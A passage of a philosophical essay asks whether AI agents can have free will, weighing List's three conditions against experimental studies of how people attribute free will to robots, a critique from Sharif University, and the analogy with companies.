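Here *F* compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and *df* is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The description of the robots' feelings explained about 1.4% of the variation in judgments of free will. In Björnsson and Shepherd's study, determinism explained about 18% and controllability about 7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and participants, but the gap is wide. If the true effect is as small as 1.4%, a study of 278 people has only about a 50% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 550 people.

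To find out which feelings mattered, Nahmias and colleagues also measured how far each student thought the robots could have basic emotions, such as fear and happiness, and social ones, such as guilt, pride and regret. After accounting for these judgments, the effect of the description fell from 0.31 to almost nothing (0.003). Judgments about social emotions most strongly predicted whether students attributed free will to the robots. Whether students thought the robots could experience music or the smell of food did not independently predict it. The researchers varied the description at random, but not the students' opinions about emotion, so the link might partly reflect students who like robots rating them higher on everything.

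Nahmias and colleagues mention other studies, then still under way, in which most people seem to regard aliens as both conscious and free. This suggests that people deny robots free will because they assume robots lack something, not just because robots aren't human.

In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked 25 Spanish-speaking participants to imagine John in the driving seat of his autonomous car. They judged whether the car acted freely when John kept his hands off the wheel, and whether John acted freely when he touched it. Participants attributed freedom to John more often than to the car. A sample of 25 is weak evidence, and the story didn't describe how the car made decisions. Participants who said the car did not act freely might have thought that it had no feelings, no options or no control over where it was going.

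All of these machines are imaginary or barely described. A study of the refund agent could give participants its actual records, including cases in which it changed its decision, and then ask about each of the four conditions separately.

### Can we describe free will from outside?

List would not be troubled if people turned out to associate free will with feeling. He thinks that people who choose also happen to feel, but that the concept of free will does not require feeling. He treats free will as *third-personal*, meaning that an observer can describe it from outside, and consciousness as *first-personal*, meaning that it consists in what a subject undergoes. On this view, a philosophical zombie, which acts exactly like a person but feels nothing, would have free will. A machine that had experiences but never chose or controlled anything would be conscious but would not have free will.

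The zombie meets List's three conditions, so it is free by his definition, but someone who thinks free will requires feeling will say that it only resembles a free agent. The example therefore establishes less than it seems to. List's case rests on his view of what the concept is for. If we use "free will" to explain why a committee member voted yes, her beliefs, aims and options explain her vote, and adding that it felt like something to raise her arm does not improve the explanation.

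We also use the concept of free will to decide whom to resent and whom to thank. The philosopher Peter Strawson based responsibility on these *reactive attitudes*, and it seems pointless to resent a thing that could never feel guilty. List can answer that this concerns responsibility, which he keeps separate from free will. Nahmias and colleagues' results fit neither side well. If feelings mattered because of blame, the description of the robots' feelings should have affected judgments of responsibility at least as much as judgments of free will, but it had no detectable effect on responsibility.

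### The critique from Tehran

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think List has defined the wrong thing. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three levels:

- *Functional autonomy*: the system flexibly pursues fixed goals without human intervention as it acts. Self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks are examples.
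- *Strong free will*: the system can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values, which the critique takes to require felt experience and emotions such as guilt and pride.
- *Moral responsibility*: the system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

The critique places all current AI systems on the lowest level and argues that List's conditions describe only that level. It also warns that developers could escape blame by claiming that the system decided. That danger is real, but denying that the system has free will is an odd way to address it, because a bank must still answer a complaint about its clerk even though the clerk has free will.

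Some of the critique's objections misstate List's view. One is that he equates free will with access consciousness, but he holds that free will does not require consciousness. Another is that he treats descriptions of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal force, but his causal control condition requires those beliefs and goals to make a difference to what the system does.

The requirement of revisable goals seems to mark a difference between people and machines. A man who has lived to make money might give up his business to care for his brother. He revises his goal because he already values his brother more, so he has to keep valuing his brother while he revises it. People can revise their deepest goals one at a time, based on the others, but not all at once.

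A machine with several goals could do the same. For example, a coding agent might have the goals of making a program fast and keeping its users' data safe, discover that it can't do both, and stop pursuing speed. One could object that both goals came from the developer, since the critique follows Robert Kane in holding that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. But this objection concerns where the goals came from, not whether the agent can revise them, and the man did not originate his love for his brother either.

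It is also unclear why revising a goal would require feeling. According to the critique, caring about a value involves feeling something about it. Nahmias and colleagues develop this idea more fully, arguing that a choice can matter to an agent only if the agent can suffer when it turns out badly and enjoy it when it turns out well. Ruth cancels the play partly because she dreads seeing lightning over a full lawn, whereas a program that scores the same outcome at minus 100 doesn't dread anything.

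They draw on Sripada, who holds that when a person cares about something, it gives rise to many of her other desires, she wants to go on caring about it, and her emotions depend on how it fares. A machine might meet the first two conditions without feeling any emotion. The disagreement is mainly about whether that would be enough.

A human case can test it. Suppose an illness permanently takes away Ruth's ability to feel emotion. She still judges that the audience's safety matters more than the takings, still cancels in thunderstorms, and would still keep her word to the actors. We would probably say that she had suffered a terrible loss, but not that she now cancels plays unfreely. A defender of the critique could reply that she is relying on convictions she formed when she could feel. To answer that, we would have to imagine a Ruth who had never felt any emotion, and few people would trust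 their judgment about her.

The Tehran critique thus identifies something that many people may want from a free agent, but it doesn't show that List's conditions are insufficient. The experiments it relies on also don't establish its claim that people grant free will to robots only if they presume that the robots are conscious. In the best controlled study, the description of the robots' feelings explained only about 1.4% of the variation in judgments of free will.

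### Whether the awareness must be felt

The candidate definition mentions awareness, but whether that makes felt experience part of the definition depends on what the awareness is supposed to do.

At half past four, Ruth is on the phone about a broken ticket printer. She isn't thinking about the storm, and knowing that the decision is hers may not feel like anything at that moment, but she still knows it. If the church rings back about the hall, she will take the call herself, and if a colleague asks who is deciding, she will say, "I am." Her knowledge is access conscious, meaning that it is available for reasoning, speech and action, and this lets her plan around her own later decision.

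Neil Levy similarly argues that an agent is responsible for an act only if she is conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance, because this allows all of her values to bear on what she does. He means access consciousness and treats felt experience as irrelevant.

A feeling of choosing is a poor guide to whether a person chose, since people can feel somewhat responsible for a movement that another person made with their hand. This weakens the objection that real awareness of choosing must include such a feeling. The robot studies also don't suggest that people look for this feeling when they attribute free will. Their attributions were predicted by whether the robots could feel guilt, pride or fear, which has more to do with caring how a choice turns out than with sensing that one is making it.

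So access consciousness satisfies the awareness condition. If free will also requires felt emotion, that is a fifth condition, and it is clearer to list it separately than to treat it as part of "awareness". The definition would then no longer be operational for machines, because no agreed test for felt experience exists, but this is not evidence that the ordinary concept lacks the condition.

### Companies

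A board of directors considers two sites for a factory, compares the costs, chooses one and records in the minutes that the board has decided. The company has options, compares them and acts on the result, and the minutes give it a working record that the decision was its own. On most views, a company feels nothing beyond what its members feel.

List thinks companies arguably meet his three conditions for free will, and he uses them as a precedent for free will in AI. Economists already explain companies as agents that choose whatever brings the most profit. To answer the objection that a company is a puppet of its managers and markets, he cites Kendy Hess, who argues that companies act for their own reasons and respond to reasons through their own procedures.

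This shows that we already attribute choices to things without feelings of their own, but it shows less about free will. People readily say that a bank chose to close a branch, but it sounds odd to say that the bank closed it of its own free will, except perhaps to deny that a regulator forced it to. A company also consists of people, who can be ashamed of what it did, and customers who resent the bank may actually resent its directors.

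Astobiza's study compared a robot called Sophia with humans, whom it represented with a company called Speakers Inc. and a photograph of a group of people. Participants attributed a mind more consistently to Speakers Inc. than to Sophia, but they may have been judging the people in the picture. An AI agent has no members who could feel things on its behalf, so the comparison between AI agents and companies is weakest where felt experience matters.

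People can apply part of a concept without the rest, as they do with companies. The law lets a company sign contracts and holds it to them, but people don't generally mourn a company when it is dissolved.

### Changing the concept on purpose

Manuel Vargas, who calls his position *revisionism*, distinguishes what people believe about free will from what they ought to believe. He thinks ordinary beliefs are partly libertarian and require powers we have no good reason to think we have. He would drop that part but keep the practice of praising and blaming, because it helps people recognise moral considerations and act on them. The best account of free will may therefore differ from what people believe.

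A defender of the candidate definition could use this approach, granting that many people think determinism rules out free will but recommending the definition anyway. This would change little about when we hold people responsible. The translator would still have to honour her contract, and the sleepwalker would still have an excuse.

Dropping the requirement for felt emotion, if people do require it, would be a bigger step. It too would change nothing among people, since those who can choose can almost always feel, but it could change a great deal for machines. People might start to think that any agent that chooses can also be wronged or deserve thanks, when the definition supports neither conclusion. A revisionist has to show that the new concept serves the old one's purposes, and this one would not serve all of them. One remedy is to say "free will in the sense of the four conditions"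 until people have settled what else they want from the term.

On the present evidence, "free will" looks more like "death" than like "bridge" or "virus". Choice is central to what people say they mean by free will, and it strongly predicts when they attribute it, so a definition based on choice still describes the ordinary concept. But people place humanlike robots near the middle of the scale, and changing a few sentences about determinism or control moves their answers by a point or more, so they don't seem to have a settled rule for machines. Applying the candidate definition to an artificial agent would therefore make the ordinary concept more precise by choosing one answer to a question that human cases left open.

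A larger experiment could overturn this verdict. It would describe four machines, one for each combination of being able or unable to choose and able or unable to feel, and four aliens that differ in the same ways. If participants agreed that a machine could choose but still firmly denied it free will because it couldn't feel, and said the same about the matching alien, the candidate definition would be replacing their concept. If feeling made no difference once they agreed that the machine could choose, the machine would be a new instance of their existing concept.
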